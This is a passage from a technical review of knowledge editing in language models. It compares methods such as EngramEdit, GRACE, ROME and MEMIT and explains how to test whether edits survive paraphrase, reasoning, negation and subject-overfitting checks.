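If shared weights are the problem, one remedy is to give each fact its own weights. EngramEdit, which Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, does this in LongCat-Flash-Lite by changing only the model's embeddings for short runs of tokens. These embeddings are lists of numbers stored in a lookup table, which holds nearly half of the model's 68.5 billion parameters. At each position in a text, the model looks up the runs of two, three and four tokens that end there and adds their embeddings to its computation.

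For each edit, the model first writes four other wordings of the prompt. EngramEdit then finds the change at the end of the subject's name that would make the model give the target for all the wordings, and spreads it over the embeddings that these wordings use. It solves for all the edits in a batch together by minimizing

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Here B holds the changes that the wordings need, A records which wording uses which embedding, and U holds the updates uⱼ to the embeddings. The weights λⱼ are larger for short or common runs of tokens, because changing their embeddings would affect many other texts.

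After 5,000 CounterFact edits, only 49 had failed on the edited wording. Of these, 48 involved facts that shared at least one updated embedding with another edited fact. Such sharing was rare:

| Facts | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared an updated embedding | 433 | 48 | 11.1% |
| Shared none | 4,567 | 1 | 0.02% |

For example, edits to "University of Oxford" and "Bishop of Oxford" could both need to change the embedding for "of Oxford", and a change that suits one may not suit the other. The comparison alone doesn't prove that sharing an embedding caused the failures, since names with common endings might be harder to edit for other reasons. But a separate experiment shows that each edit depends on very few embeddings. After 2,000 edits, Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for the fact being tested, on average fewer than five of the 9,253 updates. Of 5,850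 prompts that had passed, 5,228 then failed. Switching off the same number of other updates made none fail.

The edits also did little general damage. After all 5,000, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks, whereas ROME and MEMIT collapsed within 1,000 edits. The wrong answers are therefore more likely to come from a short list of overlapping facts, which a tester can find in advance, than from damage to the whole model.

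The number of correct answers is less certain. The 49 failures are edits after which the old answer still scored at least as high as the target, so an edit could pass even if a third answer beat both. After 2,000 edits, ordinary fine-tuning also passed this test 94.9 per cent of the time on the same model, while its score for neighbouring facts fell from 86.8 to 43.8. The paper's only free-generation test of edited facts uses questions that combine several of them. With step-by-step reasoning, EngramEdit answered 36.92 per cent of two-fact questions correctly, nearly three times as many as the next best method but far below 99 per cent. Those questions are harder than asking for a single fact, so the true success rate for single facts probably lies between those two figures.

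EngramEdit also needs a model with this kind of lookup table. Cai and colleagues tested only one, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use similar designs.

### Relapse during reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an edit has more opportunity to fail. He et al. edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found that its output often began with the target but then moved away from it.

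The clearest example of the model returning to its old answer involves the star Tau Herculis, which the edit was supposed to place in a made-up constellation called "Hornax". The model first called Hornax the Latin name of the constellation Hercules, then said Hornax was the name of the star, and finally gave the old answer, "Hercules".

In other attempts, the model began with all or part of the target but didn't keep to it. Asked for the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, it started with the target, "Dagobert", then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I. The traditional answer is Oedipus. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the edit seems to have linked Eteocles to Frankish history without establishing Dagobert as his father. For the spouse of Atreus, the model first gave the target, Darius III, but later answered that no spouse was on record. For the child of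 Kanye West, it wrote part of the target, "William Walker Scranton", and then discussed a film role that West never played.

Scoring only the final answer would count all four as edits that never took effect. To detect a relapse, the tester has to save the reasoning and label its first answer separately from the final one. If the first answer is the target and the final one isn't, the edit changed what the model recalled, but the model dropped the target while checking its answer.

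He and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their figures rule out later edits as the main cause for AlphaEdit. On 100 ZsRE facts, it scored 43 per cent when each edit went into a fresh copy of the model and 46 per cent when all the edits went into one copy. ROME fell from 36 to 1 per cent in the same comparison, so its drop was caused by making the edits in sequence.

Keeping the new fact in the prompt seems to help, since IKE, which does this and adds worked examples, scored 94 per cent on the same questions. The targets may also make relapse look more common than it would be in practice. Making a Frankish king the father of a Greek hero conflicts with much of the model's other knowledge, so a model that checks its work may reject the edit. A true correction would conflict with less of that knowledge, though plenty of old knowledge may still support an outdated fact. The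 fairest test uses the corrections the edited model will need and lets it reason for as long as it would in use.

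## Testing whether an edit survives paraphrase, and finding out why it does not

An edit lost under paraphrase still passes on the edited wording, so finding one takes a good set of paraphrases.

### Writing the paraphrases

A paraphrase should have the same correct answer as the edited wording and give the model the same information. Within that limit, a good set varies both the vocabulary and the sentence structure. These prompts could follow an edit made with "To whom was Grete Stern married?":

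| Prompt | What changes | Paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" | Vocabulary | Yes |
| "Grete Stern was married to" | Structure (a statement to complete) | Yes |
| "Name the person Grete Stern married." | Structure (a command) | Yes |
| "Please answer the question: To whom was Grete Stern married?" | Added context | No |
| "To whom was Ringl married?" | Alias (Ringl was Stern's nickname) | No |
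| "Which Argentine photographer did Grete Stern marry?" | Added clue to the target | No |
| "What nationality was Grete Stern's spouse?" | Needs a second fact | No |

The prompts marked "No" are worth testing too, but separately, because an edit can survive one kind of change and not another, and a pooled score would hide the difference. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested several methods on 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from Popular, a set about widely known subjects. On CounterFact, IKE edits to LLaMA2-7B scored 89 per cent on paraphrases but at most 5 per cent on prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. On Popular, IKE scored 93 per cent on the edited wording but 5 per cent when the prompt used another name for the subject. ROME scored 73 per cent with those other names.

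A language model can write the paraphrases, but they need checking, because if one changes the meaning of the question, a correct answer to it will look like a lost edit. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, had several models reword questions from TruthfulQA and used a judge to decide whether the meaning had stayed the same. Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 98.71 per cent of the time, largely by staying close to the original wording. Qwen2.5-3B varied its wording far more but preserved the meaning only 64.68 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 varied its wording almost as much as Qwen2.5-3B and preserved the meaning 96.41 per cent of the time.

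Meng and colleagues based CounterFact's paraphrases on ParaRel, a curated collection of differently worded prompts for the same facts. In the released records, an unrelated sentence usually comes before the reworded prompt, so CounterFact tests rewording and added context together. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for QAEdit, and Yang and colleagues checked some of them by hand. One paraphrase per fact is enough to compare methods, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular edit is safe.

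### Loss rate and success on every paraphrase

The loss rate leaves out edits that never worked on the edited wording:

loss rate = (edits that pass on the edited wording but fail on the paraphrase) / (edits that pass on the edited wording)

Most papers publish only reliability, R, and generalization, G. With one paraphrase per fact, these give a minimum loss rate of (R − G) / R, or zero if G is larger than R. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues report 0.560 reliability and 0.576 generalization for FT-M under their realistic protocol. The minimum loss rate is therefore zero, but FT-M could have lost up to three quarters of its working edits under paraphrase if it answered the paraphrases correctly for facts where the edited wording failed.

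With several paraphrases per fact, there are two ways to summarize the results. Average success is the share of all paraphrases that the model answers correctly. All-paraphrase success is the share of edits for which it answers every paraphrase correctly. Suppose that 100 edits pass on the edited wording and each has five paraphrases:

| Pattern of failures | Average success | All-paraphrase success |
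|---|---|---|
| 20 edits fail on all five paraphrases, and the rest never fail | 80% | 80% |
| Each paraphrase has a 20% chance of failing, independently | 80% | about 33% |
| Every edit fails on exactly one paraphrase | 80% | 0% |

Both rows have the same average. In the top row, the tester can keep 80 edits and redo the other 20, but in the bottom row every edit fails under at least one wording.

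Real models differ in this way too. Yu and colleagues took questions from the SimpleQuestions collection that a model had answered correctly and reworded them. Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-V3 failed on a single paraphrase at almost the same rate, 40.12 and 39.76 per cent. But Qwen2.5-3B failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 86.70 per cent of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3 for only 51.36 per cent. If failures were independent, both figures would be about 92 per cent, so DeepSeek-V3's failures must be concentrated on fewer questions. These models had not been edited, but the same calculation applies to edited models.

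Average success estimates how often an arbitrarily worded question gets the right answer. All-paraphrase success is a better measure of whether an edit is dependable.

### Why GRACE loses nearly every edit

GRACE is the clearest case of loss under paraphrase. In the main test by He and colleagues, it reached 60.34 per cent reliability on ZsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 2.69 per cent generalization, the score on paraphrases. The unedited model scored 2.40 per cent on the same paraphrases. The table compares GRACE with other methods from that test. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) is the study's own baseline, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant one to the prompt.

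| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Minimum loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 60.34% | 2.69% | 95.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49% | 55.50% | 20.1% |
| SCR | 84.40% | 75.56% | 10.5% |
| ICE | 74.79% | 72.79% | 2.7% |
| IKE | 95.85% | 97.69% | 0% |

SCR also keeps its edits outside the model's weights, so external storage can't be what ruins GRACE. The difference lies in how each method decides that a stored fact is relevant. SCR searches its texts for one that fits the question. GRACE compares hidden states, as Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, describe:

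1. GRACE runs a prompt that the model answers wrongly and stores the hidden state that enters a chosen layer. This is the key.
2. It trains a value to replace that layer's output at the prompt's last token, so that the model gives the target.
3. It gives the key a radius, ε.
4. For each new prompt, it measures the distance from the prompt's hidden state to the nearest key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, GRACE inserts the value. Otherwise, the layer works as it did before the edit.
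5. If a new edit lands close to an existing key, GRACE widens the existing radius when the two targets agree. When they differ, it adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance between them.

With h for the new prompt's hidden state, k for the nearest key and v for its value, the rule in step 4 is:

output = v if ‖h − k‖ < ε, otherwise the layer's usual output

"Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" therefore gets the new answer only if its hidden state falls within the radius around the state for "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the hidden states of two questions with the same meaning can be farther apart than that.

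GRACE can fail even when the question is unchanged, if the text around it changes. Yang and colleagues added "Please answer the question:" before each question and put the question between the labels "Q:" and "A:". On Llama-3-8b, this cut GRACE's teacher-forced score from 0.998 to 0.412, while FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE lost at most 0.07 each. The prompt now ends with the colon after "A" instead of a question mark, so the hidden state at the last token comes from a different token and probably falls outside GRACE's radius.

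A larger radius should catch more paraphrases, but it also catches more unrelated prompts. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this trade-off on a small T5 question-answering model with 60 million parameters. They split the rewordings of each ZsRE question into two groups, using one for edits and the other for testing. Over 3,000 edits, the score on the held-out rewordings rose steadily, and it rose further with an initial radius of 3.0 than with 0.1. Editing the middle layers worked better than editing the early or late ones.

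Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2.69 per cent. In the T5 experiment, several wordings of a question could enter the codebook, so a held-out wording had more keys it could fall close to, whereas He and colleagues supplied one wording per fact. A small model trained only to answer questions may also place equivalent questions closer together than a general chat model does.

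To diagnose a GRACE failure, the tester can record how far each paraphrase and each unrelated prompt is from the edit's key. If the paraphrases are consistently closer, a larger radius will help. If the two sets of distances overlap, no radius can separate them, and the edit needs another layer or more keys. If a paraphrase falls inside the radius and the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the stored value.

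Paraphrases falling outside the radius can't be the only problem, at least in some models. On the ZsRE paraphrases, GRACE scored 0.38 per cent with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 2.31 per cent for the unedited model, and 0.23 per cent with Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 3.07 per cent. A paraphrase outside every radius gets the unedited model's answer, so if that were the only problem, the scores would not have fallen. Presumably some paraphrases triggered an entry that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

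### ROME's key comes from the subject

ROME reads its key at the last token of the subject's name instead of the end of the prompt. A left-to-right model computes the hidden state at each token from that token and the text before it, so nothing after the name can change the key. "Grete Stern was married to" and "Grete Stern had a spouse called" produce the same key, even though they end differently. Text before the name can change it, which is why ROME averages over random openings:

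k\* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject's name and each xⱼ is one of 50 random openings, between two and ten tokens long.

To test whether the choice of token matters, Meng and colleagues made the same kind of edit at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits succeeded on paraphrases most often at the subject's last token, with a peak around the 18th layer. With the usual settings, ROME succeeded on 96.4 per cent of CounterFact's paraphrases. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change succeeded on 99.1 per cent of the wordings used for the edits but only 48.7 per cent of the paraphrases.

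Those figures come from CounterFact's probability comparison, which is lenient. Under the realistic protocol on QAEdit, Yang and colleagues found that ROME's score on Llama-3-8b fell from 0.691 on the edited wording to 0.570 on the paraphrase, so at least 17.5 per cent of the edits that worked on the edited wording failed on the paraphrase. Even when both wordings share a key that retrieves the new value, later layers still have to combine that value with a differently worded relation.

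Given this difference between the methods, any paraphrase set would benefit from some prompts that change only the words before the subject and others that change only the words after it. If a ROME edit fails mostly on the first kind, the key is probably the problem. If it fails mostly on the second, the key is fine and the problem arises later in the computation. ROME's design also has a drawback, because the same key is present when someone asks where Stern was born, so the edit can affect that answer too.

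### Fitting one prompt leaves the others undetermined

Ye and colleagues give a general reason why no edit can guarantee the answer to a paraphrase. An edit specifies some text, such as the question about Stern followed by "Horacio Coppola". Let p be the probability distribution over the texts in the edit and P the edited model's distribution. In the ideal case, training makes the two match on everything that p contains:

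KL(p ‖ P) = 0

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Let z be a paraphrase that does not appear in the edit, so p(z) = 0. The condition does not constrain how the model continues z. One edited model could answer "Horacio Coppola" to both wordings, another could answer "Ernst Weber" to only the paraphrase, and both would fit the edit perfectly. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because the training data does not determine which of the possible models is right.

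The inductive bias determines which model results from an edit. It includes everything in the original model and the editing method that favours one solution over another. GRACE is biased towards applying the edit to prompts with similar hidden states, and ROME towards applying it to prompts with the same subject. Ye and colleagues mainly discuss questions that combine several facts, but the argument applies to any prompt outside the edit.

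The argument shows that an edit is not guaranteed to survive paraphrase, but it does not show that failure is likely. If the original model processes two wordings in much the same way, a change to the shared part should affect both. ROME's results suggest that this often happens. The argument is most useful as a warning that a perfect score on the edited wording is no evidence of how the model will respond to paraphrases.

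The results of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the setup. In the CounterFact test by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT2-XL succeeded on 97 per cent of edited wordings but only 9 per cent of paraphrases. With LLaMA2-7B, it succeeded on 45 per cent of edited wordings and 43 per cent of paraphrases. The reported results come from changing the first layer of GPT2-XL and layer 21 of LLaMA2-7B. Because both the model and the layer differ, we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

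Small changes to a method's settings can matter as much as its design. Ye and colleagues adjusted a few settings of an existing editing method and outperformed MEMIT-LTI, which adds constraints to stop edits from overfitting. Two laboratories that both use MEMIT may therefore lose quite different shares of their edits under paraphrase. The record of each edit should include the layer, the number of training steps and the other settings.

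### Prompts that bring back the old answer

An edit can also fail because of what comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the target to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old answer when certain text precedes it. One of their examples changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. They used three kinds of added text:

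- a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer
- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

These prompts add context to the original prompt but keep its exact wording, so none of them is a paraphrase. The study's only test of paraphrases is its generalization score, which uses the same probability comparison as CounterFact.

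The two kinds of test give very different results. Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia summaries to test edits made with AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. These edits scored 100 per cent on the edited wording and 83.90 per cent on paraphrases, but the model returned to the old answer in 72.53 per cent of cases when a summary came before the prompt. With ROME, the edits scored 94.92 per cent on paraphrases, and the model returned to the old answer in 54.95 per cent of cases.

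These percentages overstate how common superficial edits are. To build the test sets, Xie and colleagues edited models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept only the cases where the added text brought back the old answer.

The study's attempt to find the cause is more valuable. Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and again with the added text. They then copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the second run into the first and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

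Copying the state at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely, mainly when the state was copied in the earlier layers. The new answer still ranked above the old one, so the added text seems to weaken the new fact there without restoring the old one. Copying the state at the prompt's last token had a stronger effect, mainly in later layers, where the old answer became more likely than the new one.

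The researchers traced the later effect to attention. When they set the output of selected late attention layers to zero and repeated the copying, the old answer no longer overtook the new one. They then switched off individual attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that were promoting the old answer. For ROME edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, this cut the old answer's average probability from 57.17 to 35.58 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16.49 to 20.71 per cent. These heads contribute to the old answer's return, but even without them it remained more probable than the new one.

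Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. But the heads may partly be copying a name from the added text, since all three kinds of text contain the old answer. A tester could check this by replacing the old answer in the added text with a different wrong answer. Suppose the old answer was "Ernst Weber" and the added question is "Was Grete Stern married to Otto Brandt?". If the model now answers "Otto Brandt", it is taking the name from the prompt, and the result is weak evidence about what the edit left behind.

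Cao and colleagues compared successful and failed edits and also found that attention matters. Attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the support for the new answer, while attention and feed-forward parts together suppressed the old one. Their method, MEGA, adjusts the model's internal states in those layers as it answers. On LLaMA2-7B, it succeeded on 91 per cent of CounterFact's paraphrases, compared with 81 per cent for ROME. On the two sets of prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, MEGA scored 100 and 97 per cent, and ROME scored 3 and 41 per cent. Part of MEGA's success must come from a separate detector, because MEGA steers the model only when the detector classifies a prompt as concerning the edited fact.

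The copying technique also works for true paraphrases, provided that the tester can access the model's internal states:

1. Run the edited wording, which gives the target, and a paraphrase that fails.
2. Copy the state at the subject's last token from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time.
3. Do the same with the state at the prompt's last token.

If step 2 restores the target, the paraphrase has disturbed how the model represents the subject. In step 3, copying from the final layer will always restore the target's first token, because that state determines what the model writes next. The informative result is therefore the earliest layer at which copying works. If copying works only in late layers, the two runs still differ in some way that affects the answer until near the last layer.

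### Subtracting the failures of unedited models

Models also fail on paraphrased questions about facts that nobody has edited. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Hallucination-R1, to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer wrongly. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in their original wording, and counted a failure only if a judge confirmed that the paraphrase meant the same as the original.

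On SimpleQuestions, LLaMA-3.1-8B failed on a single paraphrase 34.83 per cent of the time, and on at least one of five paraphrases for 71.11 per cent of questions. GPT-5's failure rates were much lower, at 9.91 and 26.04 per cent, but even its correct answers often depended on the wording. A loss rate of 20 per cent after editing may therefore reflect only the model's usual sensitivity to wording rather than a fault in the edit.

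Nobody should subtract these particular figures from an edited model's loss rate, because the paraphrases are harder than ordinary ones by design. When a smaller version of Hallucination-R1 wrote them, LLaMA-3.1-8B failed on 23.66 per cent of single paraphrases instead of 34.83 per cent. The baseline has to come from the same kind of paraphrases as the edit test:

1. Choose control facts that the unedited model answers correctly, with the same relations as the edited facts and subjects that are about as well known.
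2. Write the same number of paraphrases for them, with the same generator or templates.
3. Measure the control facts' loss rate, L₀, with the same stopping rule and judge.
4. Compare it with the loss rate of the edited facts, L.

The simplest correction is L − L₀. If ordinary instability and the edit cause failures independently, the edit's own loss rate is

(L − L₀) / (1 − L₀)

For example, if L is 46 per cent and L₀ is 28 per cent, the edited facts fail 18 percentage points more often. Ordinary instability alone would leave 72 per cent of the edits intact, so the loss rate among those edits is 25 per cent (0.18 / 0.72).

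Testing the control facts in the edited model is also useful. If their loss rate has risen, editing has made the model less stable in general, not just on the new facts.

A second baseline corrects for paraphrases that the unedited model already answers with the target. Leaving these out gives a fairer measure of the edit. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues report that GRACE scored 0.018 on the edited wording and 0.103 on the paraphrase under the realistic protocol. GRACE edits hardly ever take effect in that test, so most of the 0.103 probably comes from answers the unedited model already gave. Correcting GRACE's ZsRE result for such answers reduces it from 2.69 per cent to a gain of about 0.3 percentage points.

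### Training on paraphrases

The most direct remedy is to include several wordings in the edit. The idea goes back to 2021, when De Cao and colleagues required edits to produce consistent answers to equivalent questions. They added automatically generated paraphrases when training their learned editor, which made the edited answers more consistent.

A comparison by Meng and colleagues shows both the promise of this approach and its main risk. They tested that editor, called KE, and MEND on GPT-2 XL. The standard versions had trained on a text-generation task, and the researchers also trained versions on the test sets' own kind of data:

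| Editor and test set | Paraphrases, standard | Paraphrases, retrained | Neighbouring facts, standard | Neighbouring facts, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE, ZsRE | 61.4% | 90.0% | – | – |
| MEND, ZsRE | 65.3% | 99.3% | – | – |
| KE, CounterFact | 75.4% | 95.8% | 30.9% | 6.9% |
| MEND, CounterFact | 65.4% | 97.0% | 37.9% | 5.5% |

Retraining MEND nearly eliminated its failures on paraphrases, but on CounterFact the edits also spread to almost all the neighbouring facts. An editor that gives the new answer to every prompt would score perfectly on paraphrases. The retrained versions had also learned the format of each test set, so the gains and the damage can't be attributed to paraphrases alone.

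Some newer methods, such as EngramEdit, build several wordings into each edit. GRACE could similarly store a key for each wording, and the T5 experiment suggests that this would help. Yu and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions. Their models were learning to answer more consistently in general, so the result suggests that paraphrase training can also reduce the ordinary instability.

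Hartvigsen and colleagues avoid paraphrases because equivalent questions are often expensive to collect. Ye and colleagues argue that the extra data and computation defeat the purpose of an edit, which is meant to need little of either. The first objection is much weaker now that a language model can write usable paraphrases in bulk. The extra computation remains, but for a few important corrections, using five or ten wordings of each seems worthwhile when the alternative is an edit that works for only one.

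A method trained on some paraphrases of an edit can still fail on others, so the test paraphrases should differ in kind from the training ones. If the edit uses questions about Grete Stern, the test can use statements to complete, commands and relation words that never appeared in training, preferably from a different generator. The test should also include neighbouring facts, such as the husbands of other photographers, because an edited model could pass every paraphrase by answering "Horacio Coppola" for all of them.

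## Checking that a correct answer is not a reflex to the subject's name

All paraphrases of a question have the same correct answer, so an edit can pass every one for the wrong reason. A model that wrote "Horacio Coppola" whenever it read the name Grete Stern would get them all right, but it would also write "Horacio Coppola" when asked what Stern did for a living. Researchers call this subject overfitting, meaning that the edit has linked the target to the subject alone instead of to the subject and the relation together.

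Three kinds of control question can expose it:

| Control | Example | Right answer | Reflex answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another relation | "What was Grete Stern's profession?" | "Photographer" | "Horacio Coppola" |
| Negation | "Grete Stern was not married to" | Anyone else | "Horacio Coppola" |
| True or false | "True or false: Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola." | "True" | "Horacio Coppola", or a guess |

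In the first two, the target is the wrong answer. In the third, the model has to use the new fact without writing the target.

### The EVOKE benchmark

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built a test set called EVOKE to measure overfitting. It contains 1,489 edits, all to false answers, from CounterFact and from RippleEdits, a collection for testing the consequences of edits. In one example, the edit changes where the musician Spike Hughes came from, replacing London with Philadelphia. EVOKE then sets six tasks:

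| Task | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Spike Hughes originates from" | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | "Spike Hughes is native to" | Philadelphia |
| Subject specificity | "The profession of Spike Hughes is" | musician |
| Relation specificity | "Max Mosley originates from" | London |
| Multi-hop reasoning | A question about the famous food of Hughes's home city | cheesesteaks |
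| Prefix distraction | The new fact about Hughes, followed by "Max Mosley originates from" | London |

The first two tasks use CounterFact's probability comparison. In the other four, the target is wrong, and the edit overfits if

P(target | prompt) > P(correct answer | prompt)

In the original experiments, ROME edits to GPT-J passed 99.27 per cent of the paraphrase tests. On questions about a different relation of the same subject, however, the edit's target was more probable than the correct answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the unedited model.

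GPT-J dates from 2021, but newer models have the same problem. Ye and colleagues ran EVOKE on several of them, making one edit at a time. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, in per cent. The first column of figures is a success rate, and the others are overfitting rates.

| Method | Paraphrases passed | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
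| Unedited | 8.49 | 2.18 | 10.44 | 6.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.69 | 88.21 | 92.22 | 71.29 |
| MEND | 77.55 | 25.98 | 60.12 | 45.26 |
| ROME | 99.22 | 57.42 | 15.50 | 32.60 |
| MEMIT | 99.42 | 72.93 | 18.28 | 43.43 |

MEMIT passes 99.42 per cent of the paraphrases, but in 72.93 per cent of questions about another relation of the same subject, the edit's target is more probable than the correct answer. The rate is similar on Mistral-7B (70.31 per cent) and Qwen3.5-9B (75.33 per cent). The edits barely affect answers to questions about other subjects, which CounterFact uses to test locality. A MEMIT edit can therefore do well on reliability, generalization and locality while disturbing most of what the model knows about the subject. Fine-tuning also overfits to the relation, which a CounterFact locality test would catch.

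Low overfitting means little if the edit is weak. On Llama-2-7B, FT-L overfitted to the subject in only about 5 per cent of cases, but it passed only 21.53 per cent of the paraphrases.

The figure of 72.93 per cent comes from comparing two probabilities, not from counting the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues also published the target's average probability for the models they tested. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, the target was more probable than the correct answer in about 77 per cent of questions about another relation, but its average probability was 39 per cent. If the model sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would give the target about two times in five.

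The two MEMIT scores also seem to come from different edits. EVOKE has 2,062 paraphrases and 10,310 questions about other subjects, which is two and ten for each of 1,031 edits. That leaves 458 edits, which matches the number of questions about another relation. Those questions come from RippleEdits, while the questions about other subjects come from CounterFact. The contrast between the scores is too large for this to explain, but a tester has to ask both kinds of question about the same edit to find out whether its correct answer is a reflex.

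### Where the reflex comes from

ROME and MEMIT compute their key from the subject's name, so only the value can keep the target out of answers about the subject's other relations. But the search for that value mainly optimizes for producing the target after the edited wording. ROME also penalizes changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", but this protects only one other prompt. As with paraphrases, the edit does not specify what the model should answer to the remaining prompts, so giving the target whenever the name appears fits the edit as well as the intended fact does.

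Part of the problem may be the size of the change. Ye and colleagues found that the usual settings for ROME and MEMIT search for the value in very large steps, which push the subject's hidden state far outside its normal range, and that the limit meant to contain it is too loose. When they cut MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25, the hidden states returned to their normal range and overfitting fell. This was the adjustment that outperformed MEMIT-LTI.

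Zhang and colleagues designed MEMIT-LTI, which trains the edited model to process the question as the unedited model does when the new fact is in its prompt. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced subject overfitting from about 77 to 52 per cent but also lowered the paraphrase score by five points.

Adding paraphrases to an edit is the natural remedy for loss under paraphrase, but it can strengthen the reflex. Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT either five paraphrases of the new fact or five other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters. With the paraphrases, MEMIT did better on reworded prompts and worse on every other task. This makes sense, because several wordings that all lead to the same answer teach the model that the wording doesn't matter. With the other facts, it overfitted less on all four overfitting tasks. Some of that gain came from the researchers modelling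 the added facts on the test questions. It still seems sensible to include a few unchanged facts about the subject when an edit includes several wordings, and then to test with different facts.

### Negated prompts and true-or-false statements

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried the other two controls. They tested nine methods that rewrite selected weights, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and MEMIT-LTI, on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, from each of four test sets: CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and WikiCounterfact, another collection of false answers. General damage from so many edits may have affected the results.

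Their example is the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They made each edit with either a positive or a negated sentence, then tested it with either a positive or a negated prompt. The first letter of each score stands for the edit and the second for the test:

| Score | Edit | Test prompt | Is "English" a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | "… is English" | "… is" | Yes |
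| PN | "… is English" | "… is not" | No |
| NN | "… is not English" | "… is not" | Yes |
| NP | "… is not English" | "… is" | No |

All four scores are the percentage of outputs that exactly match the target, so PP and NN should be high, and PN and NP should be low. MEMIT's results on Llama3-8B-Instruct were:

| Test set | PP | PN | NN | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
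| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, the edited model still gave "English" or the equivalent answer to 69.4 per cent of the negated prompts. The other eight methods scored between 66.9 and 76.7 per cent. On WikiCounterfact, however, no method's PN score was above 8.2 per cent with Llama or 14.8 per cent with Qwen, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four sets is too strong.

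For the true-or-false test, they joined the prompt and the target into a statement and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen completed 93.4 per cent of the prompts with the target but labelled only 37.3 per cent of the statements true. Llama completed 98.2 per cent of the prompts with the target and labelled 64.6 per cent of the statements true.

The scoring makes that drop look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, but apparently kept those that went from true to false. Suppose that the model labels 60 statements false and 40 true before the edit, and that afterwards it labels 40 of the first group and 30 of the second true. Excluding those 30 gives a score of 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. Counting only the 60 statements first labelled false gives 40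 out of 60, or 67 per cent.

A model may also favour "true" or "false" whatever the statement. With EMMET, another of the nine methods, Qwen completed only 38.2 per cent of the MQuAKE prompts correctly but accepted 74.1 per cent of the statements. The edits had probably made it more likely to answer "true" to any statement. A fair test therefore needs false statements as well. After the Darrieux edit, the model should accept "English" and reject both "French" and "German".

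A reflex to the subject's name would produce the target, so it does not explain why a model fails the true-or-false test by answering "false". This failure looks more like what Gu and colleagues call surface compliance, in which an edited model reproduces the target but keeps its original knowledge. The change of format may also contribute, since the true-or-false questions use a chat format with instructions, while the edits are plain sentences.

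### Do these failures prove that edits use shortcuts?

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which adding a little meaningless noise to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Both methods search for a small change that produces a chosen output, and neither requires the change to make sense. Liu and colleagues argue that if an edited model gives the same answer whether the prompt contains "is" or "is not", the edit has probably linked the name to the target through such a shortcut.

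The argument needs a comparison with unedited models, which their negation tables don't include. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide something close to it in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They took questions that models had answered correctly, inserted a negation and checked whether the answer changed. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, for example, a model may still say "Madrid". Without any editing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its answer in 56.7 per cent of cases on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and in 86.5 per cent on questions from RippleEdits. Newer models do better but still often repeat their answers. Over six test sets, GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52.0 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 39.7 per cent.

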